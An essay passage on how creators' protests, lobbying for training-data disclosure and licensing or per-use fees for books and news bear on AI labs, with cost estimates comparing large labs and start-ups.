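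Some musicians objected to a dangerous use of AI. In 2025 Deerhoof, Massive Attack and others withdrew or moved to withdraw their songs from Spotify because its chief executive, Daniel Ek, had invested in Helsing, which makes military drones and AI for weapons. Their complaint was about war and did not directly involve the labs that make chatbots. Spotify's monthly users rose from 696 million to 713 million in the next quarter.

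Creators' aims overlap with AI safety more in their lobbying than in their bargaining. The writers' union has supported bills that would make developers disclose the copyrighted works they train on. Outside researchers could use these disclosures to check, for instance, whether a model was trained on the questions in a safety test.

Higher data costs would probably favor the richest labs without slowing them much. In 2024 HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 each for a three-year AI licence and kept the same amount, so each book cost the developer $5,000. At that price, a million books would cost $5 billion for three years, or about $1.7 billion a year. The yearly cost is 5% of what Anthropic took in over the year to September 2026, and about what it spent on short-term computing power each month that summer. A start-up with $200 million a year could license only 120,000 books even if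 it spent all its money on them.

Payment by use would be easier on small developers. At a tenth of a cent for each answer that draws on a newspaper, a start-up that gives a million such answers would pay $1,000, while a lab that gives 10 billion would pay $10 million. Reach, a British newspaper group, has a usage-based deal with Amazon. But such fees wouldn't slow a lab's training, because the lab would owe them only after it had built the model and begun selling it.
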